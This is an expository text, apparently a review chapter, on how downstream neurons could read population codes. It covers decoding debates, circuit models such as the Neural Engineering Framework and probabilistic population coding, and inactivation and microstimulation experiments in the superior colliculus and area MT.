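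They also point out a problem even for someone who only wants to know what the activity varies with. A classifier trained on cats and dogs uses only the features that separate the two. If that feature is friendliness, the classifier will label a friendly teddy bear a dog with high confidence, while a rabbit, a furry living pet like both, may land on the boundary. An uncertain result can therefore mean that the new item resembles both categories or that it resembles neither. Adding a neutral third category helps, though the researcher still doesn't know which features separate it from the others.

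### Does the decoded information predict behaviour?

Ritchie and colleagues propose to fix this by bringing in behaviour, which depends on how the brain itself reads its signals. They argue that a simple correlation between decoding and performance is not enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone experiences a visual illusion because early processing affects later processing, but the information may still have to change form before it can guide a response. They want a psychological model of how the structure of the activity produces the behaviour. For example, people's judgments of how similar two objects look should match the similarity of the corresponding activity vectors.

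Another such model predicts reaction times. A linear classifier divides the space of possible activity vectors with a boundary, and vectors far from the boundary are the clear cases. If the brain draws a similar boundary when people categorise objects, they should respond faster to the clear cases. *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) used this prediction to compare the brain regions where a category can be decoded with those where distance from the boundary predicts reaction times.

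The researchers analysed two sets of fMRI data, each from 15 people who looked at pictures of objects (92 in one set, 118 in the other) while doing an unrelated task. For each distinction, such as animate versus inanimate, 50 other people categorised the same pictures online as quickly as they could. The researchers moved a small sphere through the brain data and trained a linear classifier on the voxels inside it at each position. For the central voxel, they recorded how accurately the classifier labelled new data and how strongly the objects' distances from the classifier's boundary correlated with people's reaction times to them.

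| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first data set) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate objects, none for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate (second data set) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate objects, none for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, none for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | none for either |
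| Food or not food | 1,092 | none for food, 154 for other objects |

Animacy was decodable along the whole ventral visual pathway, which runs from the back of the brain along its underside and is important for recognising objects. The proportion of voxels that also predicted reaction times rose along this pathway. Animacy was also decodable in the prefrontal cortex, but activity there did not predict reaction times. Three further distinctions, including tools versus other objects, were not decodable anywhere.

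The gap between the two columns supports Ritchie and colleagues, but probably exaggerates the difference. The reaction-time test compares objects within one category, and the second data set had only 27 animate objects, so a modest relationship could easily have missed significance. Grootswagers and colleagues warn against treating the missing correlations as evidence that the brain ignores the information, since people might use it in another task or read it in another way. It is also unclear why inanimate objects never showed the effect. People may look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none. The brain's procedure would then differ from the classifier's.

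A positive correlation between how easily an object is decoded and how quickly it is recognised shows that the information is in a format the brain could use, but not that the brain uses it. An object that is typical of its category, or large and colourful, might be both easier to decode and quicker to recognise. The researchers say that showing the brain uses the information would require intervening on the region concerned.

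### Information that is present but not explicit

Defenders of linear decoding reasonably argue that it shows more than the presence of information. Because a linear decoder is weak, its success shows that the information is in a simple format. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, note that researchers call information "explicit" when downstream neurons could read it out directly, and that they usually test for this with linear decoding.

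The retina shows why format matters. Its output contains all the information the visual system gets from light reaching the eyes, including whether an animal in view is a cat or a dog. But a cat produces very different retinal activity when it turns, moves or passes into shadow, and the activity vectors for all possible views of cats are so intermingled with those for dogs that a weighted sum with a threshold cannot separate them. Later stages of the visual system transform the activity so that a readout of this kind can tell cats from dogs.

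This may seem to conflict with a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If a later stage r₂ receives everything it knows about the stimulus s through an earlier stage r₁, then

I(s; r₂) ≤ I(s; r₁),

where I is the mutual information. Processing can lose information about the stimulus but never add any. It can, however, make more of the information usable by a reader of limited capacity.

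Consider two neighbouring light detectors, each of which is either on (1) or off (0), with all four combinations equally likely. There is an edge between them if one is on and the other off. The pair carries two bits of information and fully determines whether there is an edge. Yet a weighted sum with a threshold classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, because no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Now let the detectors drive two cells with rates

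max(0, r₁ − r₂) and max(0, r₂ − r₁).

The sum of these rates is 1 if there is an edge and 0 if there isn't, so a linear readout is always right. The new cells respond the same way to two lit detectors as to two dark ones, so the total information has fallen from 2 bits to 1.5. But a linear readout can now get more information about edges.

Linear decoding provides evidence about format only if the test is hard enough. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder could distinguish one photograph of a cat from one of a dog using activity in the retina, since any two images produce different patterns there. Using many photographs doesn't solve the problem if the same ones appear in training and testing, because a decoder with thousands of weights can fit them individually. To show that the category is explicit, the researcher has to test the decoder on new cats and dogs. Even then, the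 decoder may depend on the shape of the ears or of the eyes, and further experiments with artificial images are needed to determine which.

The reply also assumes that neurons read linearly, and this part of it is weaker. An fMRI classifier adds up voxels, but no neuron receives a voxel's average as input. The comparison is fairer with recorded neurons, but there may still be no downstream cell with the fitted weights. Suppose one neuron's rate contains a signal plus noise, and another's contains only the same noise. A linear decoder will subtract the second from the first and recover the signal perfectly. A real neuron could do this only if it received input from both and the second inhibited it by exactly the right amount. A variable can therefore be linearly decodable from a population even if the neurons that receive the population's output cannot extract it.

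The assumption can also be too strict. Kriegeskorte and Douglas mention that single neurons might implement some simple nonlinear readouts, such as a response that depends on how close the incoming activity is to a preferred pattern. A neuron that responded to the squared difference between the two light detectors' activity would detect the edge without any intermediate cells. The edge would already be explicit in the detectors' activity for that neuron, although a linear decoder would fail to find it.

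## How could downstream neurons read a population code?

A downstream neuron receives spikes through its connections and responds to their combined effect. Unlike an experimenter, it cannot fit a decoder to recordings in which the true stimulus is known. If anything in the brain reads a population code, it has to do so through the strengths of these connections and the responses of the receiving neurons. Theorists have proposed several circuits that could do this. Most of the support for these circuits comes from mathematics and simulation, which are better evidence of what a brain could do with a population code than of what any brain does.

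### From decoders to connection weights

The most general method is the Neural Engineering Framework, which Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson published as a book in 2003. A modeller chooses the quantity each population should represent and the computation that should link one population to the next, then uses the framework to calculate the connection weights. The University of Waterloo's *Three principles of neural engineering quantified* summarises the framework in three principles, the first of which defines a representation by a nonlinear encoding and a linear decoding.

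The encoding has two steps. Each neuron i has a gain αᵢ, a constant background current bᵢ and an encoder eᵢ, which is an arrow of length one in the neuron's preferred direction. When the represented vector is x, the current entering the neuron is

Jᵢ = αᵢ(eᵢ·x) + bᵢ,

and the neuron fires at the rate aᵢ = Gᵢ(Jᵢ). The function Gᵢ describes how the cell turns current into spikes. It is nonlinear, if only because a cell below its threshold does not fire at all. Together the two steps produce the neuron's tuning curve.

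The decoding is a weighted sum, x̂ = Σ aᵢdᵢ. The framework finds the decoders dᵢ by least squares, much as the optimal linear estimator does. *A Unified Approach to Building and Controlling Spiking Attractor Networks* (Eliasmith, 2005) handles individual spikes by using the brief current that each one triggers in the receiving cell. In the paper's simulations, this current decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the overlapping pulses add up to a smoothed version of the firing rate.

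Now suppose that a second population should represent the same x. Neuron j in that population needs the current αⱼ(eⱼ·x) + bⱼ, but the only thing that reaches it is the activity of the first population. Putting the decoded estimate in place of x gives

αⱼ eⱼ·(Σ aᵢdᵢ) = Σ (αⱼ eⱼ·dᵢ) aᵢ.

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum of firing rates. The connection from neuron i to neuron j therefore needs the weight

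wⱼᵢ = αⱼ(eⱼ·dᵢ),

which is the receiving neuron's gain times its encoder times the sending neuron's decoder. The circuit never has to compute x̂ as a separate step.

The same substitution works when the second population should represent a function of x. The modeller leaves the encoding alone and solves the least-squares problem again, this time for decoders that return f(x). Take two neurons that respond to a single number x with the rates

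a₁ = max(x, 0) and a₂ = max(−x, 0).

If x is 0.6, the rates are 0.6 and 0; if x is −0.6, they are 0 and 0.6. The decoders (1, −1) return 0.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second, which is x. The decoders (1, 1) return 0.6 both times, which is |x|. Two target populations could take these two readings from the same spikes at the same moment. (Whether the neurons then stand for x, for |x| or for both is a separate question.)

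Other functions need more neurons. With only these two, the best linear decoders for x² over the range from −1 to 1 are (0.75, 0.75), which give 0.75 at x = ±1, where the answer is 1, and 0.375 at x = ±0.5, where it is 0.25. Adding one neuron that fires only when x is above 0.5 and another that fires only when x is below −0.5 improves these estimates to 0.96 and 0.20. The decoding is still linear, but the tuning curves have kinks at different values of x, so their weighted sum can approximate a curve. According to the University of Waterloo account, linear decoding therefore doesn't restrict a circuit to linear computations. The account also mentions a model in which neurons compute the cross product of two vectors.

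A population can also read its own activity. Eliasmith simulated 200 spiking neurons that hold the horizontal position of the eyes. They receive a signal for the eyes' velocity and have to add it up over time, then keep the total after the signal stops. The current from each spike decays within a few milliseconds, so the population decodes its estimate of position and feeds it back to itself at full strength to replace what was lost. The feedback weights come from the same formula, except that the encoders and decoders belong to the same population.

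### What the weights leave open

In the framework's weight formula, each synaptic weight is the product of a decoder and the receiving cell's gain and encoder. The weights therefore reflect the decoders only indirectly, and nobody could read a decoder off them. According to the University of Waterloo account, the decoders have "no directly observable counterpart" in the brain. Changing one connection alters both the function the circuit computes and the receiving cell's tuning curve. On this view, nervous systems don't have to keep encoding and decoding separate, although the distinction helps researchers understand them.

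A small example makes this precise. Let a target neuron with gain 2 and encoder −1 read x from the two neurons above. Its weights are

2 × (−1) × (1, −1) = (−2, 2).

Now describe the circuit differently. Say that the target reads −x, for which the decoders are (−1, 1), and give it the encoder +1. Its weights are

2 × 1 × (−1, 1) = (−2, 2).

Both descriptions apply to the same circuit. The target fires more as x becomes more negative, and an experimenter who measured every synapse and current would find no evidence favouring either description.

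The same freedom exists in any number of dimensions. Let y = Mx, where M is any invertible change of coordinates, such as a rotation or a stretch. The decoders for y are Mdᵢ. To receive the same current as before, the target neuron needs the encoder (M⁻¹)ᵀe, and the product of the two is

((M⁻¹)ᵀe)·(Mdᵢ) = e·dᵢ.

The weight has not changed. (The new encoder may no longer have length one, in which case the gain absorbs the difference.)

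Earlier, the weights 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5 recovered x + y from three neurons that prefer 0°, 45° and 90°. A target cell with those weights might be reading the hand's movement (x, y) and responding best to diagonal reaches. It might equally be reading the changes in length of two muscles, x + y and x − y, and responding only to the first. Tracing the connections therefore would not settle the dispute over whether such neurons represent the hand's movement or the changes in muscle length.

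The weights would still rule out some readings. No choice of gain and encoder turns the decoders for x, (1, −1), into the weights (2, 2), so a target with those weights is reading |x| rather than x. The weights between large populations reveal more. Barak and Romani (2020), in *Mapping low-dimensional dynamics to high-dimensional neural activity*, write all the weights as a product, J = φAW, in which W contains the decoders, φ the encoders, and A the transformation between them. If 1,000 neurons send a two-dimensional vector to 1,000 others, the million weights between them depend on only about 4,000 numbers. Finding that pattern in real connections would be evidence that only two dimensions pass between the populations, and would identify the two-dimensional set of readings, but not the choice of axes within it.

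Barak and Romani also found limits to the recipe. They applied a simplified version to the ring model, in which neurons have preferred angles all around a circle and their activity forms a single bump. The resulting weights matched the known model, but the bump was stable only if each neuron responded over more than half of the circle. When the bump had to move, the neurons' activity drifted away from the tuning curves the modellers had specified, although the linear decoder still returned the correct angle. Barak and Romani expect that noise, which their version left out, might remove the instability, and that an extra represented dimension could supply the missing inhibition. Adding a dimension for that purpose would be strange if the represented vector were simply a fact about what the neurons stand for.

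The framework's other bold claim is that linear decoding loses very little information. A nonlinear decoder can never extract less information than a linear one, but the gain is generally less than 5%, according to the Waterloo account, which draws on a 1997 book by Rieke and colleagues about decoding spike trains. This claim applies to recovering a signal to which the neurons respond, not to everything that the activity determines. For example, a linear readout of the retina can't separate cats from dogs, however well it might recover the brightness of each point in the image.

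### Reading out a likelihood

An estimate of a stimulus doesn't indicate how reliable it is. *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations* (Jazayeri and Movshon, 2006) argues that the brain often needs more than a best guess, and describes a simple circuit that would supply the extra information. The circuit has one output neuron for each candidate value of the stimulus, and each neuron signals how likely its candidate is, given the spikes that have arrived.

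If the expected total is left out, the log likelihood in the earlier maximum likelihood formula is a weighted sum of spike counts, so a single layer of connections can compute it. The output neuron for a candidate θ needs an input weight of ln fᵢ(θ) from each neuron i, where fᵢ is that neuron's tuning curve.

Jazayeri and Movshon work out the case of direction-tuned neurons in area MT. With a circular version of the bell curve for the tuning, the log likelihood becomes

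ln L(θ) = κ Σ nᵢ cos(θ − θᵢ),

where nᵢ is the spike count of neuron i, θᵢ is its preferred direction, and κ is larger for narrower tuning. The output neuron for leftward motion receives excitation from cells that prefer left and inhibition from cells that prefer right. Cells that prefer up or down have no effect on it.

Suppose that eight neurons with preferred directions 45° apart, starting at 0°, fire 8, 6, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 2 spikes, and let κ be 3, the value in Jazayeri and Movshon's simulations. The output neurons for 0°, 45°, 90° and 180° then receive 35.0, 30.7, 8.5 and −35.0. Only the differences between these inputs matter. The first two differ by about 4.2, so motion at 0° is roughly 70 (e^4.2) times as likely to have produced these spikes as motion at 45°. If the output neurons were more finely spaced, the most active one would be the neuron for about 14°.

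For neurons of this kind, the population vector already points to the most likely direction, because the sum Σ nᵢ cos(θ − θᵢ) is the vector's projection onto the direction θ, which is largest when θ is the vector's own direction. The array adds the whole curve around that peak. A longer population vector gives a steeper curve and so a more confident reading.

Later neurons can use the same array for different tasks. To identify a direction, they pick the most active output. To choose between two known directions, they compare two outputs, and to detect a faint movement in an expected direction, they compare one output with a criterion. A circuit that reduced the activity to a single best estimate would lose some of the information needed for the other tasks.

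The supplement to Jazayeri and Movshon (2006) lists four assumptions behind the readout. First, the average activity of the population has to stay the same whatever the value of the stimulus. The cricket's four cells don't meet this condition, and their tuning curves also fall to zero, where the logarithm would require an infinitely strong inhibitory connection. Second, a stronger stimulus has to scale the tuning curves up without changing their shapes. Third, the log likelihood has to be linear in the spike counts, as it is for Poisson noise and some other kinds. Fourth, the readout treats the noise as independent across neurons.

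The last assumption is false for MT, where cells with similar preferences tend to fluctuate together. Jazayeri and Movshon defend it by arguing that these correlations vary with the stimulus, so a circuit would have to identify the stimulus before it could correct for them. When predicting behaviour, they include the correlations and accept that the readout is then suboptimal. This seems reasonable for a model of the brain, which may well be suboptimal in the same way.

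In *Decoding the activity of neuronal populations in macaque primary visual cortex*, Graf, Kohn and colleagues (2011) applied the same kind of weighted sum to simultaneously recorded V1 neurons to estimate the tilt of a stimulus. An analysis like this can show whether the sums work on real spikes with real correlations, but it would take evidence from V1's targets to show whether they have the required weights.

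### Settling on a value

The circuits described so far pass activity forward once. In most of the cortex, neurons also connect to others in the same area, and these connections can improve a population code before downstream neurons read it. In *Statistically Efficient Estimation Using Population Coding*, Pouget, Zhang and colleagues (1998) showed that a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back on one another, can make a nearly optimal estimate and keep it as a population code.

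Deneve, Pouget and Latham, in *Divisive Normalization, Line Attractor Networks and Ideal Observers*, extended the result to a more realistic type of network. Their simulated patch of visual cortex has units that prefer different tilts and different stripe widths. Noisy input sets the units' initial activity, and the network then repeats a cycle of three operations. Each unit averages the activity of units with similar preferences, squares the result, and divides it by a constant plus a multiple of the total squared activity nearby:

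uᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼoⱼ, then new oᵢ = uᵢ² / (S + μ Σ uₖ²).

Here oⱼ is the activity of unit j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i, and S and μ are constants. Physiologists had already proposed this kind of division, called divisive normalisation, as a general mechanism in the visual cortex, where it keeps responses within a workable range.

For example, one cycle could replace each of the eight spike counts above with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's count, then square the results. The unit that prefers 180° starts with 2 of the 20 spikes, although its neighbours are silent. After the cycle, its share of the total falls from 10% to about 1%, while the combined share of the two most active units, at 0° and 45°, rises from 70% to 78%. The direction of the population vector changes only from 13.6° to 13.8°. Repeated cycles turn a ragged pattern into a smooth hill of activity,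 and the position of the peak is the network's estimate.

Deneve and colleagues compared the variance of this estimate with the Cramér–Rao bound. When the input noise had constant variance, the network's variance was 16.6% above the bound, while a population vector computed directly from the same input had about 39 times the bound. When the noise variance equalled the mean activity, the network was 8.8% above the bound and the population vector had about eight times the bound. The population vector does worse because it adds in every unit's noise at full strength, including noise from the many units that prefer very different stimuli, whereas the network damps those units first.

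The network does well for a mathematical reason. Its smooth hills form a continuous line of stable states, one for each value of the stimulus, and noise pushes the activity off that line. When the noise is small, the final error depends only on the part of the noise that lies along one direction in the space of activity vectors. If this direction matches the one in which the average activity moves as the stimulus changes, the network reaches the bound for constant, independent noise. The match was imperfect in the simulations, and the theory predicted a variance 15% above the bound, close to the 16.6% that Deneve and colleagues measured.

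The network does not need to settle completely. After two or three cycles, it was nearly as accurate, and its units responded to contrast more like real neurons. In a fully settled network, a unit's response jumps from zero to its maximum at a threshold contrast, while real neurons respond more gradually. A few rounds of local averaging, squaring and division therefore approximate a maximum-likelihood search with little computation. Beck, Latham and Pouget (2011), in *Marginalization in Neural Circuits with Divisive Normalization*, use the same operation in computations that eliminate an unwanted variable by summing over all its possible values.

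Deneve and colleagues suggest that the cortex may contain no special area that decodes the sensory areas, and that each layer of cortex might instead be a nearly ideal reader of the layer before it. This extrapolates a long way from a simulation of one patch of cortex. Noise enters the model only with the input, but Pouget and colleagues acknowledge in their 2003 review that real populations are noisy at every moment, so the network would have to remove noise while more kept arriving. The method also requires every stimulus value to produce a pattern of the same shape. The cricket's cells don't meet this condition, because a wind at 45° activates one of them and a wind at 90° activates two.

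### Adding spikes to combine evidence

People take the reliability of evidence into account when they perceive things. Pouget and colleagues describe an experiment by Ernst and Banks in which participants judged the height of a bar that they could both see and touch. The bar's visible surface consisted of dots, which the experimenters shifted randomly in depth to make vision less reliable. A robot created the feel of the bar by pushing back against the participants' hands. Participants relied on each sense roughly in proportion to its reliability, as Bayes' rule requires.

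For two independent cues with bell-shaped likelihoods, the rule is simple. Each cue counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If one cue indicates a value of 10 with variance 4 and the other a value of 15 with variance 1, the precisions are 0.25 and 1. The combined estimate is

(0.25 × 10 + 1 × 15) / 1.25 = 14,

and its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than that of either cue.

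In 2006 Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed that downstream neurons could read a population code by adding spikes. In their theory, called probabilistic population coding, a population's activity on a single occasion represents a probability distribution over possible values of the stimulus.

If the neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves of width σ and Poisson noise, the most likely stimulus is the average of their preferred values, weighted by their spike counts, as in the earlier example. The variance of the distribution is σ² divided by the total number of spikes. With σ = 4, the two cues give the following results.

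| Population | Total spikes | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cue | 4 | 10 | 16/4 = 4 |
| Second cue | 16 | 15 | 16/16 = 1 |
| Sum of the two | 20 | (4 × 10 + 16 × 15)/20 = 14 | 16/20 = 0.8 |

A third population would combine the cues optimally if each of its neurons received connections of equal strength from one matching pair of neurons. No neuron would need separate information about which cue was more reliable, because a clearer stimulus evokes more spikes and so has more influence on the sum.

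This depends on the noise. The probability of the activity r has to take the form

p(r|s) = φ(r) exp(h(s)·r),

so that the stimulus affects it only through a weighted sum of spike counts, and the weights h(s) must not change with the reliability of the cue. Multiplying two such probabilities adds their exponents, which is why adding spikes multiplies the evidence. Poisson noise qualifies. So do some kinds of correlated noise. If the two populations have different weights h(s), the third population needs a weighted sum of their activity instead of a plain one.

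Gaussian noise with a fixed variance v doesn't qualify. If a cue of strength g scales the average responses to g f(s), the cue contributes (g/v) r·f(s) to the exponent. The correct combination of two cues is then g₁r₁ + g₂r₂, so the circuit would have to estimate each cue's strength and multiply the responses to that cue by it.

The main criticism predates the proposal. Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998), in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes*, examined the distributions that Poisson decoding can yield from bell-shaped tuning curves, and found the range too narrow. A single spike brings the variance down to σ², so the distribution can never be wider than a tuning curve. It can't have two peaks either. For example, a rat might be unsure which of two places 100 cm apart it is in, so that place cells for both are active. If σ is 10 cm and each group of cells fires three spikes, the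 decoded distribution has its mean halfway between the two places and a standard deviation of about 4 cm, which virtually excludes both places.

Baseline firing or tuning curves of another shape can produce a second peak, but in the example that Zemel and colleagues tested, the peaks were much too narrow. They also object that Poisson decoding treats all uncertainty as noise in the spikes. If the firing stayed constant for long enough, an observer could collect enough spikes to shrink the decoded distribution to a point. Yet an image can be ambiguous even to a noiseless observer. When a long edge moves behind a small opening, for example, many different motions produce the same view.

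Charles Anderson had proposed an alternative in 1994. It gives each neuron its own small distribution, called a kernel, and averages the kernels, weighting each in proportion to its neuron's firing rate. The rat's six spikes then decode to two humps, one at each place. This scheme has the opposite weakness, because the average can never be sharper than its kernels.

So the same six spikes can be decoded as near-certainty that the rat is in the middle or as an equal chance that it is at either end. According to Zemel and colleagues, the kernels need not exist anywhere in the brain and are part of how a researcher interprets the code. If that is right, recording the place cells would not be enough to find out what the rat's brain represents about its position. A researcher would also have to know how later neurons respond when both groups fire together.

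Pouget, Beck and colleagues (2013) claim in *Probabilistic brains* that there is strong behavioural and physiological evidence that the brain represents probability distributions. The behavioural evidence is persuasive but limited. People see a moving pattern as slower when its contrast is low, and the 2003 review attributes this to an expectation that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the image is poor. A brain that kept only the most likely speed would not be expected to show this effect. But several codes could produce the same behaviour, so an experiment that measures only people's judgments doesn't favour adding spikes over Anderson's kernels.

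### Is an explicit estimate ever necessary?

Theorists disagree about whether the brain has to extract a single value at any stage before it acts. Pouget and colleagues argued in a 2003 review that it almost never does. Their main example of computing one population code directly from another is finding the direction of an object relative to the head. If the eyes are turned 10° to the right and the object appears 5° to the left of where they are looking, it lies 5° to the right of where the head is pointing. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to combinations of the object's position on the retina and the position of the eyes. Weighted sums of their activity can produce a population code for direction relative to the head, without any cell performing the subtraction 10 − 5.

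This method needs many neurons, in principle one for every combination of preferred values. With 20 retinal positions and 20 eye positions, that is 400 cells, and a third variable with 20 values would raise the number to 8,000. The cricket's code uses only two cells for each dimension, but it can't support such computations.

Some decisions don't need an estimate either. To judge whether a line tilts slightly left or right of vertical, a circuit could add up the neurons' spikes instead of estimating the tilt and comparing it with vertical. Each neuron's spikes would be weighted by f′/f, the slope of its tuning curve at vertical divided by the curve's height there, and the sign of the sum would give the direction of the tilt. Neurons that prefer vertical get a weight of zero. Pouget and colleagues cite psychological and physiological studies in which people and animals appear to weight neurons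 this way.

The opposing answer starts from the fact that a body can do only one thing at a time. According to Jazayeri and Movshon, the standard view is that the brain identifies a stimulus by collapsing the population's activity to a single value. Even in their own model, the identification task ends by selecting the most active output neuron. The need for selection is clearest when the options conflict. An animal that could escape through a gap on the left or right must choose one rather than blend the two plans, because the average of the two routes leads into the wall between the gaps.

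This is a good argument that something has to settle the choice before the muscles act, but a weaker one for an explicit estimate, if that means a signal whose size equals the chosen direction. In the network of Deneve and colleagues, the activity settles on one value but still forms a hill spread over many units, and the researchers had to use a population vector to find its peak. A motor system could read such a hill with one weighted sum for each muscle. The first single quantities to appear would then be the muscle forces rather than the direction of the movement.

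## What do downstream neurons in fact read?

Some of the clearest evidence about how a brain reads a population of neurons comes from experiments that silence or stimulate part of the population and measure what the animal then does. Eye movements suit these experiments because each one has a direction and a size that experimenters can compare with the predictions of different decoders.

### Silencing part of the superior colliculus

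The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, contains a map of saccades, the rapid jumps that bring the eyes to a new target. Each place on the map corresponds to a jump of a particular direction and size. Because the neurons are broadly tuned, many of them fire before every saccade, and something downstream has to turn this activity into a single movement.

*Microstimulation in a spiking neural network model of the midbrain superior colliculus* sets out two competing proposals. In vector averaging, the saccade is

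S = Σ FₙMₙ / Σ Fₙ,

where Fₙ is the firing rate of neuron n and Mₙ is the saccade that corresponds to its place on the map. In linear summation, each spike from neuron n adds a small fixed movement ζMₙ, where ζ is a constant. If neuron n fires Kₙ spikes, the whole saccade is

S = ζ Σ KₙMₙ.

The two rules can predict the same saccade when the colliculus is intact. Suppose the target is 10° to the right, and three groups of neurons that prefer rightward saccades of 5°, 10° and 15° fire one, two and one spikes respectively. The averaging rule gives 10°, and so does the summing rule if ζ is 1/4. If one group is silenced, the two rules predict different saccades.

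| Group silenced | Averaging | Summation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10° | 10° |
| Prefers 5° | 11.7° | 8.8° |
| Prefers 10° | 10° | 5° |
| Prefers 15° | 8.3° | 6.3° |

Lee, Rohrer and Sparks (1988), in *Population coding of saccadic eye movements by neurons in the superior colliculus*, ran this test in monkeys by injecting lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into a small part of the colliculus. Saccades to the target that matched the silenced site kept their normal direction and size. Saccades to nearby targets missed in the direction away from that matching target, and some overshot. Averaging predicts this pattern, whereas simple summation predicts that the saccades in the example always fall short.

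The saccades were also slower than normal, which averaging does not explain, since halving every firing rate leaves the average unchanged. Other recordings link low firing rates in the colliculus to slow saccades. Summation explains the slowing, and it can also explain the endpoints if the sum stops after a fixed number of spikes. If the eyes in the example stop after four spikes and the 10° group is silenced, the other two groups supply two spikes each, and the saccade is (2 × 5 + 2 × 15)/4 = 10°. This is the right size, but the saccade takes twice as long because the spikes arrive at half the usual rate.

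So the inactivation rules out a plain sum but not every reader that adds spikes. Experiments that stimulate two sites at once leave a similar ambiguity. Kasap and van Opstal (2018), in *Double Stimulation in a Spiking Neural Network Model of the Midbrain Superior Colliculus*, note that such stimulation moves the eyes by roughly a weighted average of the saccades each site produces alone, although recordings from single neurons suggest that the effects of individual spikes add up. If the two sites inhibit each other, the division needed for averaging could take place inside the colliculus, and the neurons that receive its output would only have to add.

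### Stimulating area MT

Area MT of the visual cortex is convenient for the opposite experiment, adding activity, because neurons with similar preferred directions of motion lie together in columns. A weak current through an electrode can therefore excite neurons that mostly prefer similar directions.

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reviews experiments in which monkeys watched a cloud of dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest moved at random, and the monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a 10-microamp current through an electrode in MT while the dots were visible.

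They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it favoured the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. At one site, it had as large an effect as making an additional 20.1% of the dots move together in that direction. In one monkey, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the choices in opposite directions.

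Two findings count against the possibility that the current triggered an eye movement towards one of the lights without affecting how the monkey saw the dots. The positions of the lights varied widely between experiments, and the current had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. Damage to MT gave results consistent with those from stimulation. After the researchers destroyed a small part of it with a toxin, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction, but it could still judge the tilt of a stationary pattern as well as before.

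This is strong evidence that later areas read direction from MT in this task. It is little evidence of how they do so, because the monkey had only two options. The monkey would choose the stimulated direction more often whether later areas averaged the visual and electrical signals or followed the stronger one.

Separating these rules requires a wider range of responses from the animal. In one experiment, monkeys tracked a moving target with their eyes while experimenters stimulated MT. If the target moves right at 10° per second and the stimulated neurons prefer upward motion at the same speed, averaging predicts a diagonal movement at 7.1° per second and summation predicts one at 14.1°. The results fitted averaging much more often than summation. For smooth tracking, the counts were 55 and 6 out of 122 experiments, and for saccades to the moving target they were 70 and 2. In the other half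 of the tracking experiments, neither rule described the result because the current either seemed to impair motion processing or had no effect.

Nichols and Newsome (2002), in *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction*, let monkeys report the motion of dots as any direction around the circle. When the dots' direction and the direction preferred by the stimulated neurons were far apart but not opposite, both influenced the report, as in averaging. When they were nearly opposite, the results fitted a winner-take-all rule, in which one signal alone determines the report.

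The brain could produce this result without switching rules. Suppose a reader always adds two arrows, one for the dots and one for the current, and their relative lengths vary from trial to trial, with either up to 1.5 times as long as the other. If the arrows are 90° apart, their sum stays between 34° and 56° from the first arrow. If they are 175° apart, it ranges from 10° to 165°, and it falls near the middle only when the arrows are almost equal in length. Adding arrows can therefore look like winner-take-all when the signals are nearly opposed, so evidence for real competition is more convincing at smaller angles.

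*Linking neural population formatting to function* (Ruff, Markman and colleagues, 2025) reports such evidence, but in a different area. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots by looking at a point on a ring. Coloured sections of the ring increased or reduced the juice on offer, so the monkeys could earn more by combining the motion with the likely reward. The researchers recorded simultaneously from a few dozen neurons in MT and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions.

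Motion and reward could both be decoded from MT and from the prefrontal cortex, but the format differed. In MT, the activity vector changed in one set of directions when the motion changed and in a largely separate set when the reward changed. In the prefrontal cortex these sets overlapped, so the same activity could occur with different motions under different reward conditions.

Stimulating the two areas also had different effects. At 50 sites in MT, stimulation pulled the monkeys' reports to a direction between the dots' motion and the site's preferred direction. At 33 sites in the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys sometimes reported the motion and sometimes the site's preferred direction, but not a direction in between, even when the two were only 100° apart. Weakening the motion increased the current's influence in both areas but did not remove this difference, so the difference is unlikely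 to be due simply to a stronger current in one area.

Ruff and colleagues had predicted both results with an artificial network that used the two formats. They conclude that the format of information in an area reveals more about the area's function than the information's presence does. The experiment clearly supports this for decodability, since both variables could be decoded from both areas. It is less clear that the winner-take-all reports reveal how later neurons read the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal neurons may themselves compete until one option wins, in which case the current altered the competition and the later neurons received only the result.

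The task also affects how the brain combines MT's signals. With the rewards, Ruff and colleagues saw averaging in MT even for nearly opposite directions. Without the rewards, winner-take-all reports occasionally appeared when the directions differed by more than 150°. A reader with one fixed set of weights would not obviously behave this way.

All these experiments use an artificial signal. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such work, describes monkeys that detected stimulation at two sites in V1. The currents added up when the sites were less than a millimetre apart, but at greater distances detection depended only on the stronger one. The review warns that brain circuits may combine natural patterns of activity differently from electrical pulses.

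### Choice probability

One common method for studying what a brain reads without disturbing it relies on the variability of neurons. When a monkey judges the same ambiguous display many times, its choices vary, and so do each neuron's spike counts. A neuron's choice probability is the chance that a randomly drawn spike count from the trials with one choice is larger than one from the trials with the other. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's activity does not predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly.

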